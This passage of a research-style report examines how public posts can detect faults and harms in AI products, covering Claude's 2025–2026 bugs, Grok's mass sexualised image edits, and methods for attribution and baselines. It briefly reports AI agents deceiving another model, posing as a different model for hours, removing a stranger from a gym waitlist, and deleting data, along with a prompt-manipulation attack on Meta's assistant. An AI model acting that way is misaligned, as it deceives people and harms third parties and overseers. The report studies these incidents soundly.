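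| A server setting corrupted the output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Erratic: the same prompt could work once and then fail | Haiku 3.5, from 25 August to 4 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

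The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

These errors affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 16% of requests go wrong and each user sends 20. If the errors are random, 97% of users get at least one bad answer. If each user always stays on the same server, 16% get 20 bad answers and the other 84% get none. The real pattern was somewhere in between, so one user could truthfully say that Claude had become useless while another had noticed nothing.

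Exposure also depended on how people reached Claude. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of requests sent to the wrong server peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and was below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Google Cloud. If a post mentions only "Claude", readers cannot tell which of these services its author was using.

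Anthropic described the result as a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Sorting the posts by symptom might have helped separate the causes. Thai characters rarely appear in an English answer through ordinary error, so a few dozen posts about them after 25 August would have stood out. The routing error would have been much harder to isolate because its only symptom was worse answers.

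Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the server change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. The timing suggests that users were reacting to a real fault. But two other bugs had started a few days earlier, and Claude Code users were also angry about new usage limits, which I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) dates to 28 August. Any of these could have contributed to the spike.

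The Decoder reported that developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had opened an investigation the week before. Public complaints therefore preceded the investigation by perhaps a week and the full account of 17 September by about three weeks.

The log was incomplete at first. On 9 September it listed two bugs as resolved and reports about Opus 4.1 as still under investigation by Anthropic. Anyone checking complaints about that model against the official record that day would have found no confirmation. Eight days later, Anthropic confirmed in its postmortem that a bug had affected Opus 4.1 for four days in August.

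Users correctly noticed that something was wrong, but many guessed at the cause. A post on the blog I Like Kill Nerds suggested that Anthropic had either rushed out the usage limits and broken something, or deliberately lowered quality to save capacity. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand. Users can see that a document is full of errors, but not what happened on the server, so posts like this are much better evidence of symptoms than of causes.

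### The same problem in 2026, and complaints without a clear fault

Claude Code had a similar episode in spring 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced several weeks of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, it reduced how much the model reasoned by default. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
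- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Sorting posts by symptom could have made one Claude bug look like two. The bug deleted Claude's reasoning, which made it forgetful, and Anthropic believes this also used up customers' allowances faster. Users reported the two effects as separate problems.

Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of Claude Code didn't reproduce the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments made the bug that deleted reasoning harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. The instruction to keep messages short had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, but it was part of a broader set that was run only after the complaints.

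Outsiders had better evidence than in 2025. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) mentions an analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Claude Code stores session files on the user's computer, so someone with enough of them can check, without relying on memory or on Anthropic, whether the agent's behaviour changed on a particular date. The files won't show every change Anthropic made on its servers.

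Complaints can also spread when the company finds no major fault. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased after OpenAI launched a new model for it on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI assigned a team to investigate even though its usage and main product metrics showed no problem. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

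OpenAI found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising long conversations made answers less accurate. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained that tasks were taking longer, while OpenAI's data showed that response times had improved. Both could be true, because in some sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits.

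The specific complaints about switching languages led the team to a bug, but the general complaint that Codex was getting worse did not. The team noticed that people were using more complicated setups, which could make the same model seem worse.

An earlier case is even closer to a false alarm. Willison quotes Anthropic's reply to complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. Anthropic said its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model or the system that ran it. If that is true, people can complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't changed. But the initial investigation is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, since Anthropic's tests missed the real faults of 2025 and 2026.

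### When the company keeps the only detailed record

For both the ChatGPT update and the Claude bugs, the only detailed official record came from the company at fault. These accounts are fairly credible because they contain embarrassing admissions, such as OpenAI overruling its own testers' doubts. Outsiders can also check parts of them. Anthropic published code that illustrates the compiler bug, and InfoQ quotes a software developer who describes one of the tests as a way to reproduce it.

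The figures on scale are harder to check because only Anthropic knows how many requests went to the wrong server. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. The same error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for most of August, 16% in the worst hour and 30% of Claude Code users at least once. Anthropic disclosed all three figures, but a company that wanted to play down a fault could publish only the first. Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality on purpose.

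Some faults get almost no public explanation. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that a model had become worse after its first few days. A reply said that OpenAI had recently released a fix but didn't explain what had been wrong. One user asked when the fix had come out. Anyone checking the complaints against the fix would need at least that date.

These gaps can make public posts look like a better sensor than they are. Companies are more likely to explain a fault publicly if many people have complained about it, so measuring recall against postmortems would overestimate it, as may have happened with the UK flood records.

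Outsiders could get independent evidence by sending the same set of prompts to a model every day. If 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server and they sent 100 prompts in separate sessions, they would have a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted on any given day. The bad answer would be difficult to recognise, because Claude makes mistakes on healthy servers too. If 16% of requests were misrouted, they could expect 16 affected answers a day, which would be much easier to notice. The tests have to start before the fault does so that there are earlier results to compare with.

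The companies say they use public complaints. Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it find the 2025 bugs, and wrote in its postmortem that it needed a continuous signal from users. It also admitted that it had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes to its systems, and promised better tools for investigating those reports. In 2026 it thanked people who had sent in-app feedback or "posted specific, reproducible examples online", and said they had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

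It isn't clear how much the promised tools helped. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026, soon after the first change, whereas in 2025 it began about four weeks after the routing error started. But the 2026 change affected the default setting for everyone, and a message in the product had announced it, so complaints about it should have been easier to notice. Anthropic still found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

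OpenAI's Codex team used public complaints mainly as a prompt to investigate. It improved the feedback command inside Codex so that engineers could trace a report to the exact conversation and hardware and look for the cause. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Anthropic also needs direct reports, because its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback (Willison, 2025).

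At both companies, posts can start an investigation, but engineers often need a private report to finish it. Neither company describes a sensor with a baseline, an alarm threshold and a measured false-alarm rate.

### Grok: counting the harm directly

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to edit it, and the result appears in the same thread. Requests to undress people in photos grew during December 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that use surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

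Grok posts images from its own account on X, which removes two of the hardest problems in using posts as a sensor. Attribution is nearly certain, because X's data distinguishes these images from pictures that users upload. Researchers also don't have to estimate how often the account's images get posted, because all of them are. The total number of images also provides a measure of exposure, so researchers can calculate what share were harmful.

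Several groups did this by sampling. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared on 5 January, before X restricted the feature. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to the nine-day total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation, used a random sample of 20,000 images, and its figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

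| Researchers | Images from | Sample | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
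| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images that probably show children | 0.5% | 23,338 of 4.6 million |

Sampling error is small for the larger estimates. If CCDH's sample was random and its labels were correct, the 95% range for its total is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

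The definition matters much more, because CCDH counted realistic pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate edits of real photos from pictures of invented people. The count would also include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of people whose photos Grok altered without their consent.

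Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used a narrower definition that covered only conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They used ten accounts to check Grok's replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about two million conversations. Of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, about 3% met the definition. A language model had flagged 2,643, but only about 1,500 remained after human annotation, so a large share of the flags were apparently wrong.

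The 65% and 3% figures use different definitions, so the fall between them does not measure how much safer Grok became. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides a better comparison. It found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and announced a ban on putting real people in revealing clothing on 14 January. The drop therefore seems to have begun before X announced the ban, which a researcher relying on X's statements would not have known.

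Posts also disappear. Holyrood reported that by 15 January only 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X, so someone who began collecting that day could have missed more than 70% of them. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of these had met their definition, the share would have been 5.7% instead of 3%.

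Attribution is much less certain outside Grok's public account on X. In January, the Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls on a dark web forum where users said they had made them with Grok. The foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) attributes the images to Grok only because of those claims. The samples from X also can't be used to measure how much harm occurred on Grok's separate app and website, which let people generate images in private.

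Regulators responded quickly but have published little about the scale of the problem. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, followed on 12 January. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation early in the year. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its case in mid-October. The outside samples therefore remain the main evidence of scale. They confirm what Grok posted, but they do not establish whether X broke the law.

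xAI owns X, so it has some control over the record. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, into sexualised images on the site. Fontana and colleagues spread their requests across ten accounts partly because X might have blocked a single account.

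## Applying the highway method to AI products: names, versions and layers

Grok's account posted the images, so it was clear which product had made them. For most AI products, researchers have only what users write and attach. *Assessing Disaster Impacts on Highways Using Social Media* started with similar material. Under its matching rule, an indirect term counts only next to a confirming word. The same rule can be applied to AI products with few changes.

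### A small lexicon and eight invented posts

| Product | Direct terms | Indirect terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "chatgpt", "chat gpt" | None |
| Claude Code | "claude code" | None |
| Claude | "claude opus", "claude sonnet" | "claude" |
| Gemini | "google gemini" | "gemini" |
| Cursor, a coding tool | "cursor ide" | "cursor" |
| Copilot | "github copilot", "microsoft 365 copilot" | "copilot" |

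The confirming words are "agent", "AI", "app", "chatbot", "model" and "prompt". Before matching, the procedure converts each post to lower case and removes possessive endings and common words such as "my" and "the". It matches longer terms first, so that "claude code" doesn't also count as "claude". All eight posts below are invented.

| | Invented post | Term and neighbour | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
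| 1 | "ChatGPT told my dad to double his heart pills" | Direct | ChatGPT | Right |
| 2 | "Claude Code just wiped my repo" | Direct | Claude Code | Right |
| 3 | "Gemini season is going to ruin me" | "gemini" + "season" | Reject | Right: a star sign |
| 4 | "My cursor jumped and I deleted the wrong file" | "cursor" + "jumped" | Reject | Right: a mouse cursor |
| 5 | "Cursor agent dropped our staging database" | "cursor" + "agent" | Cursor | Right |
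| 6 | "The Copilot app showed the whole team my salary" | "copilot" + "app" | Copilot | Right, but which Copilot? |
| 7 | "Gemini deleted three years of my photos" | "gemini" + "deleted" | Reject | Wrong: a missed report |
| 8 | "Uncle Claude's model railway caught fire" | "claude" + "model" | Claude | Wrong: a false match |

The rule flags five of the eight posts, and four of those five are relevant. It misses one other relevant post, so precision and recall are both 80%. These results can't show how well the rule would work on real posts, because the eight posts were written to illustrate particular errors.

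The rule matched post 8 by mistake because "model", like "agent" and "app", has many uses outside AI. The highway version barely had this problem, since words like "freeway" nearly always refer to roads. Removing "model" from the list would fix post 8, but the rule would then miss "the Claude model at work invented a court case".

The error on post 7 is harder to fix. Adding "deleted" to the confirming words would include the post, but would also include "my cursor deleted the wrong line". A language model that reads the whole post would probably classify both correctly, and the Loss of Control Observatory uses one to screen its matches. A compromise that needs less computing is to use the language model only on posts that contain an indirect term with no confirming word nearby.

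Either way, someone has to read a sample of both the matches and the rejected posts. If 150 of 200 sampled matches for "gemini" were right, the 95% confidence interval for precision would be about 69% to 81%.

Even a better reading of post 6 may not identify the product, because several products are called Copilot. Microsoft uses the name for a general chatbot and for an assistant in its office software, and its subsidiary GitHub uses it for a coding tool. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub* page lists GitHub as the developer and deployer in an incident with GitHub Copilot, and as the harmed party in another with Microsoft Copilot. Someone who searches carelessly for "GitHub" and "Copilot" could blame GitHub for both incidents.

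A leaked salary suggests the office assistant, which can search a company's files, but the post doesn't confirm which product was involved. The researcher could record "Copilot, product unknown" or divide the post's weight among the candidates, as the UK flood map did with tweets that mentioned only Wales. Dividing the weight in proportion to each product's number of users would be risky, because the most popular product would get most of the blame whether or not it was at fault.

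The lexicon also needs earlier product names and the dates when each name was in use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues search for "clawdbot" and "moltbot", earlier names of OpenClaw, and for "bard", which Google renamed Gemini. A lexicon with only current names would miss posts that use the old ones, so reports of harm from a renamed product could seem to begin suddenly when its name changed.

### Why the right name is not yet attribution

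Post 5 correctly identifies Cursor, but Cursor users can choose among several companies' models so, as with OpenClaw, the post doesn't show whose model issued the command. Users of many smaller products may not know that another company supplies the model.

Some incidents involve two models. In one post that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then presented the job as an aid for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. A lexicon would match this post to both products, although only Claude Code deceived anyone.

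Mixing up these layers can also distort the number of incidents. The Observatory merges differently worded posts by product and action, using a list of 20 product names that includes models (Llama), applications (Cursor) and companies (Anthropic). If two people report the same deleted database, one naming only Cursor and the other only Anthropic, this step can't merge their posts, and the Observatory may count the event twice.

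A deployer may also have altered the system. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on someone else's model can add instructions, connect the chatbot to its own documents or train the model further. If the chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, the error may come from an outdated document. A customer's screenshot showing the bank's logo and the wrong rate would identify the bank but not the cause of the error.

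Even a model's name may cover several versions. An undated complaint about GPT-4o, for example, could concern the version before or after the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering to users.

Asking the system does not reliably identify the model, because a model may misstate which one it is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent running on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, that failed to start Claude Opus when its user asked for it. The agent then reportedly posed as Opus for seven hours. Anyone who posted about its mistakes then would probably have blamed Anthropic. A model can also get its version wrong without any deception, since its answer may reflect training data from before its release.

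### A record with separate fields

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that asks for the name, version and release date of each AI system involved. They want reporters to mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. These labels would also work for public posts if researchers reserved "known" for evidence that doesn't depend on the poster's word.

Suppose the author of post 5 adds a screenshot in which the model menu reads "Sonnet", and mentions that this happened at work. The record might look like this, with invented percentages:

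| Field | Entry | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Cursor | Estimated, 95% | The post's wording and the layout in the screenshot |
| Application version | None | Unknown | None |
| Model | Claude Sonnet | Estimated, 80% | The menu in the screenshot |
| Model version | The newest Sonnet on that date | Estimated, 50% | The date of the post |
| Deployer | The author's employer, unnamed | Estimated, 70% | "Our staging database" |
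| Component that failed | None | Unknown | No log |

The chance that every estimate is right is at most 50%, the confidence in the model version. A researcher could still use the record to count posts about Cursor, but should probably leave it out of a comparison between two versions of Sonnet.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) also records the component that failed, because it may not be the product named in the headline. Here, Sonnet might have ignored an instruction, or Cursor might have run a dangerous command without asking for approval. The paper treats an organisation that uses the system under its own authority as the deployer, so Post 1 would have no deployer if the father was using ChatGPT privately.

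Their coding rules require an exact quotation for every label, and a label is void if the quotation isn't in the source. This rule would suit posts too, because posts can disappear and someone else may want to check the decision. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each record a permanent identifier and stores the record separately from its classification. A researcher who later learns that the model was GPT, not Sonnet, can correct the attribution without changing the original evidence.

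### How often incident records name the companies

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, up to early September 2026. They used language models to read each record and the articles it cited, and to identify the provider, the deployer and any upstream provider. An upstream provider supplies a component, such as the model inside another company's product. They then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the companies' US securities filings.

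These 1,901 incidents can't show how often records leave out the responsible company, because an incident was included only if its record identified a provider or deployer that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the full collection, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%), such as deepfake scams, name neither a provider nor a deployer. This makes sense, because the victim of a faked voice call usually can't tell which program produced the voice.

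The study gives no overall share of records that name the deployer or the upstream provider. Counting upstream providers added 53 incidents to the 1,901, but this understates how often records name the model's supplier. The count covers only companies that file with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run inside many other products. It also excludes incidents that were already in the group because of another company.

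Deployers were harder to identify than providers. When two language models coded the same incidents, their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. The models had news articles to work from, so agreement would probably be lower for posts of a sentence or two.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is more reassuring, reporting that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database have an entry for the "alleged deployer". But that entry may not tell researchers what they need to know. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because they count only the organisation that runs the system as its deployer.

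### What can replace location

In Houston, coordinates provided a check on the matches and showed which stretch of road had flooded. AI products have no single equivalent, but four other details can do part of this work:

| Detail | Where it may appear | What it can help separate |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Screenshot layout, link, name of a cloud service | A fault in one app or on one set of servers from a fault in the model |
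| Version | Model menu, settings, log | A new model from its predecessor |
| Region of release | The author's country or language | Users who have an update from users who don't |
| Time since an update | Date of the incident and the release notes | A new fault from a long-standing one |

Knowing the access route would have been very useful during Claude's problems in August 2025, when the routing error was far more common on Anthropic's own service than on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. If posts had identified the route, a concentration of complaints from users of Anthropic's own service would have suggested a fault in its servers. Many users don't mention the route, so a researcher may have to ask them.

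Region helps most when a company releases an update in stages. Suppose US users get an update on 1 June and European users on 8 June. If complaints double in the US in the first week and in Europe in the second, the update is a likely cause. If they double everywhere on 1 June, a news story or a fault on shared servers is more plausible. This comparison needs only a rough location, but it fails if the company releases the update everywhere at once.

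Time since an update is the easiest detail to calculate and probably the easiest to misread. Outsiders know only about announced changes, and OpenAI didn't announce the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. Two products may also get updates in the same week. The date of the incident matters more than the date of the post, since people post about old incidents when a similar one makes the news.

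Dates can also expose errors in the lexicon. If the neighbour rule lets in many posts about the star sign, matches for Gemini should rise around 21 May, when the sun enters that sign. But Google usually announces new Gemini features at its developer conference in May, so a researcher would have to read some of the posts to tell which caused the rise.

### Checking matches with shared chat links

Many chatbots let users publish a conversation at a web address that identifies the service. A link that begins with "chatgpt.com/share" is much better evidence that someone used ChatGPT than the word "ChatGPT" in the post. The link can therefore confirm a match, just as a point on I-10 confirmed a match to that highway.

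To run this check, a researcher would take the posts that the lexicon matched to Gemini, keep those with a shared chat link, and count how many links lead to Gemini. A link to ChatGPT would indicate a wrong match or a post comparing the two products. The check would overestimate the lexicon's precision, because people who complain about Gemini season don't attach chat links, and so these false matches would be left out of the sample. Houston didn't have this problem because every tweet had coordinates, including the irrelevant ones.

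Links can help the researcher estimate the lexicon's recall, which the Houston map couldn't. The researcher would collect posts with a Gemini link without using the lexicon, then count how many the lexicon also finds. If it found 300 out of 500, its recall for posts with links would be 60%. Recall might well differ for other posts, because someone who attaches a conversation has less need to explain what they were using.

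Shaffer Shane and colleagues prefer links partly because they contain much more of the conversation than screenshots do. In post 1, a link could show what the father asked, whether he mentioned his other medicines and exactly what ChatGPT advised, but not whether he took the extra pills. It may also leave out saved instructions or memories that influenced the answer, and it may still be unclear which model produced the answer.

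A screenshot can't confirm even which application was used, because the person posting it supplies the whole image, including the application's layout. It often lacks the date, the earlier messages and the model menu. A menu that reads "Sonnet" shows what the user selected, but the application may have passed part of the job to another model. For coding agents, a session file or a record on the affected system is usually better evidence.

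The company can often confirm much more than outsiders can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the activity logs. Outsiders can't look up the ID, but a researcher could ask the person who wrote an important post to send the ID to OpenAI and share the reply, which might confirm the version and the time.

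### Intensity with a moving baseline

The Houston study's fixed baseline works over two weeks because the number of drivers in a city doesn't normally grow much in that time. AI products can gain users quickly, and a launch makes people post about them even when nothing has gone wrong. The baseline therefore needs two corrections:

**expected posts = baseline posts × (users now ÷ users in the baseline period) × launch factor**

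**intensity = observed posts ÷ expected posts**

The launch factor is how much posts per user usually rise at the same point after a launch. A researcher would estimate it from earlier launches that had no known fault, and set it to 1 when there has been no recent launch.

A hypothetical coding agent has 50 million users and draws an average of 100 posts a day over four weeks. It then grows to 60 million users and gets a new model. In the week after the launch, it draws an average of 240 posts a day. Earlier launches raised posts per user by a factor of 1.6 in the first week.

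**expected posts = 100 × (60 ÷ 50) × 1.6 = 192 a day**

**intensity = 240 ÷ 192 = 1.25**

Without the corrections, the intensity would be 2.4. Most of the apparent rise came from growth and the launch. The remaining 25% is doubtful because, if the factor in earlier launches ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, the intensity could be anywhere from 1.54 to 0.95.

The same formula can give a clearer result when applied to one type of harm. Suppose posts about deleted files rose from 4 a day to 24. The expected number is 4 × 1.2 × 1.6, or 7.7, so the intensity is 3.1. It stays between 2.4 and 3.8 across the same range of launch factors. Growth and launch excitement could explain this rise only if they affected posts about deleted files very differently from other posts, so the rise would be worth investigating.

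The number of users is still an imperfect measure of exposure. If the new model lets people run three times as many tasks, deletions could triple without any task becoming more dangerous. Task counts would be better, but usually only the company has them.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating baselines at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as model updates. But if a new version deletes more files and the researcher resets the baseline a week later, the new baseline includes the fault and the intensity falls back to 1. Claude's routing error, for example, was present for about three weeks before it became much worse, so a baseline from those weeks would already have included it. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the old baseline alongside the new one, at least until someone has checked the new version.

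The separate fields in the record also help researchers detect a fault in one model, which can be spread thinly across many applications. Suppose ten coding tools use the same model, each normally gets 25 posts a week, and a bad update raises each to 30. If posts arrive independently, a single tool would reach 30 in about 18% of normal weeks, so the rise in one tool is weak evidence of a fault. Together, the ten tools would go from 250 posts to 300, a total they would reach by chance in only about one week in a thousand. Researchers can combine the counts only if the records identify the model, and that may be the field users of these tools are least able to fill in.

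## Who posts, and which posts are real: self-selection, bots and fabricated evidence

Few of the people who experience a fault write about it in public, so posts can give the wrong picture even when each one is matched to the right product. Platform users also differ from the general population. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 18% of US adults said they ever use X. The share was 31% among people under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 or over, and 23% among men compared with 14% among women. According to Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of adults use Reddit. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of people with a high school diploma or less.

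Most people with an account seldom post. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* tracked 917 public accounts for three months in 2021. The most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets, and the median for everyone else was zero tweets a month. If the same split held in 2026, about 4.5% of US adults would write nearly all US adults' posts on X.

The people who post about AI faults are a narrower group still. Eastern Eye reports that software developers who use AI at work posted most of the cases the Loss of Control Observatory recorded in 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect less technical users to overlook behaviour that a developer would find alarming. They also note that confidentiality rules prevent many professional developers from sharing transcripts. The collection may therefore contain too many incidents from developers overall, but too few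 from inside large companies, where an agent could do the most damage.

### How the wrong product can look more dangerous

Consider three invented products with a million weekly users each. Developers use the coding agent and post often, while the users of the two tutoring apps rarely post:

| | Coding agent | Tutoring app A | Tutoring app B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per 1,000 users | 1 | 1 | 3 |
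| Affected users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of them who post | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Posts | 50 | 5 | 15 |

The coding agent and app A are equally faulty, but the agent gets ten times as many posts. App B is three times as faulty as the agent but gets less than a third as many posts. Correcting for exposure, as researchers do with miles driven, doesn't change this comparison because all three products have the same number of users.

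Comparing shares of complaints, as drug regulators do, corrects for developers posting more than other users only if they are ten times as likely to post about every kind of fault. Comparing each product with its own past is safer, as long as the same kinds of people keep using it.

### Harms that people seldom post about

Some people never learn that an AI system harmed them. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a member of an Australian gym from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The member had no obvious way of knowing that an agent was responsible, and only the user who benefited was likely to find out.

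An unfair refusal can be even harder to spot. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so the discrimination becomes visible when someone compares many decisions. An applicant who complains online will probably name the bank without mentioning AI, so a search using a lexicon of AI products would miss the post.

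Other people know what happened but prefer to keep quiet. Someone who lost their savings to a cloned voice may be ashamed, and a woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself may worry that posting about it will send more people to look for it. Professionals have reputations to protect. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* didn't disclose that ChatGPT had invented cases they cited, and the problem came out when opposing lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge.

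Many faults are also too dull to spread. Dai and colleagues note that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was ideal for social media because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking examples. A medical transcription tool that occasionally gets a dosing schedule wrong could do more harm and produce no popular posts, so an absence of posts about harms like these is almost no evidence of safety.

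### Google Flu Trends and the effect of attention

The best-known failure of a public sensor is Google Flu Trends, which used searches rather than posts. Launched in 2008, it estimated what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had tested about 50 million search terms against past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept 45 whose volume rose and fell with them. The estimates appeared a week or two before the CDC's figures and at first matched them closely.

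Flu Trends then missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model estimated roughly twice as many flu-related visits as the CDC recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

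One likely reason for the errors is that heavy news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this could explain errors lasting two years, and pointed to two other causes. Among 50 million search terms, some will match a few years of flu data by coincidence or because they are also popular in winter. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which prompted more people to search for flu terms.

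All three problems can affect posts about AI products. A news story about a chatbot failure makes users look for similar failures and report old ones. A researcher who tests thousands of phrases against a few known incidents will find some that fit by chance. X can also change which posts its algorithm promotes, and people write more about what they have just seen.

Official data could easily have improved Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from the CDC's own figures, even three-week-old ones, beat Google's estimates, and that combining the two worked better still. A sensor for chatbot harm has no equivalent of the CDC's figures to correct it each week. It could be wrong for two years, as Flu Trends was, but no one would be able to prove it.

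### Bots and machine-written posts

Estimates of how many accounts on X are bots vary widely. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) compares Twitter's disclosures, which put false or spam accounts below 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to, with a labelled sample in which bots made up 43% of accounts and 52% of posts. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an estimate that 9% to 15% of users were bots in 2017. These figures cover different populations, and none measures X in 2026. A sample collected to test bot detectors may also contain far more bots than the platform does.

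Error rates for bot detectors are also less reliable than they look. TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million Twitter users, got its labels from a combination of hand-written rules and seven automated classifiers, so a new detector's high score on it partly measures agreement with older detectors.

In the largest measurement for Reddit, which examined text rather than accounts, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025, *Machines in the Crowd?*) ran a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on nine million comments written in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They found little machine-written text overall. The highest monthly share was 8.5%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, and r/politics never exceeded 1.3%.

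To keep the estimate conservative, they counted a comment only if the detector was at least 99% confident. They also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which removed about three-quarters of those collected. Most complaints about a chatbot are probably too short to have been included. Some of the flagged comments may have been written by humans, because La Cava and colleagues describe AI use in r/teenagers as consistently high throughout the study, which began almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

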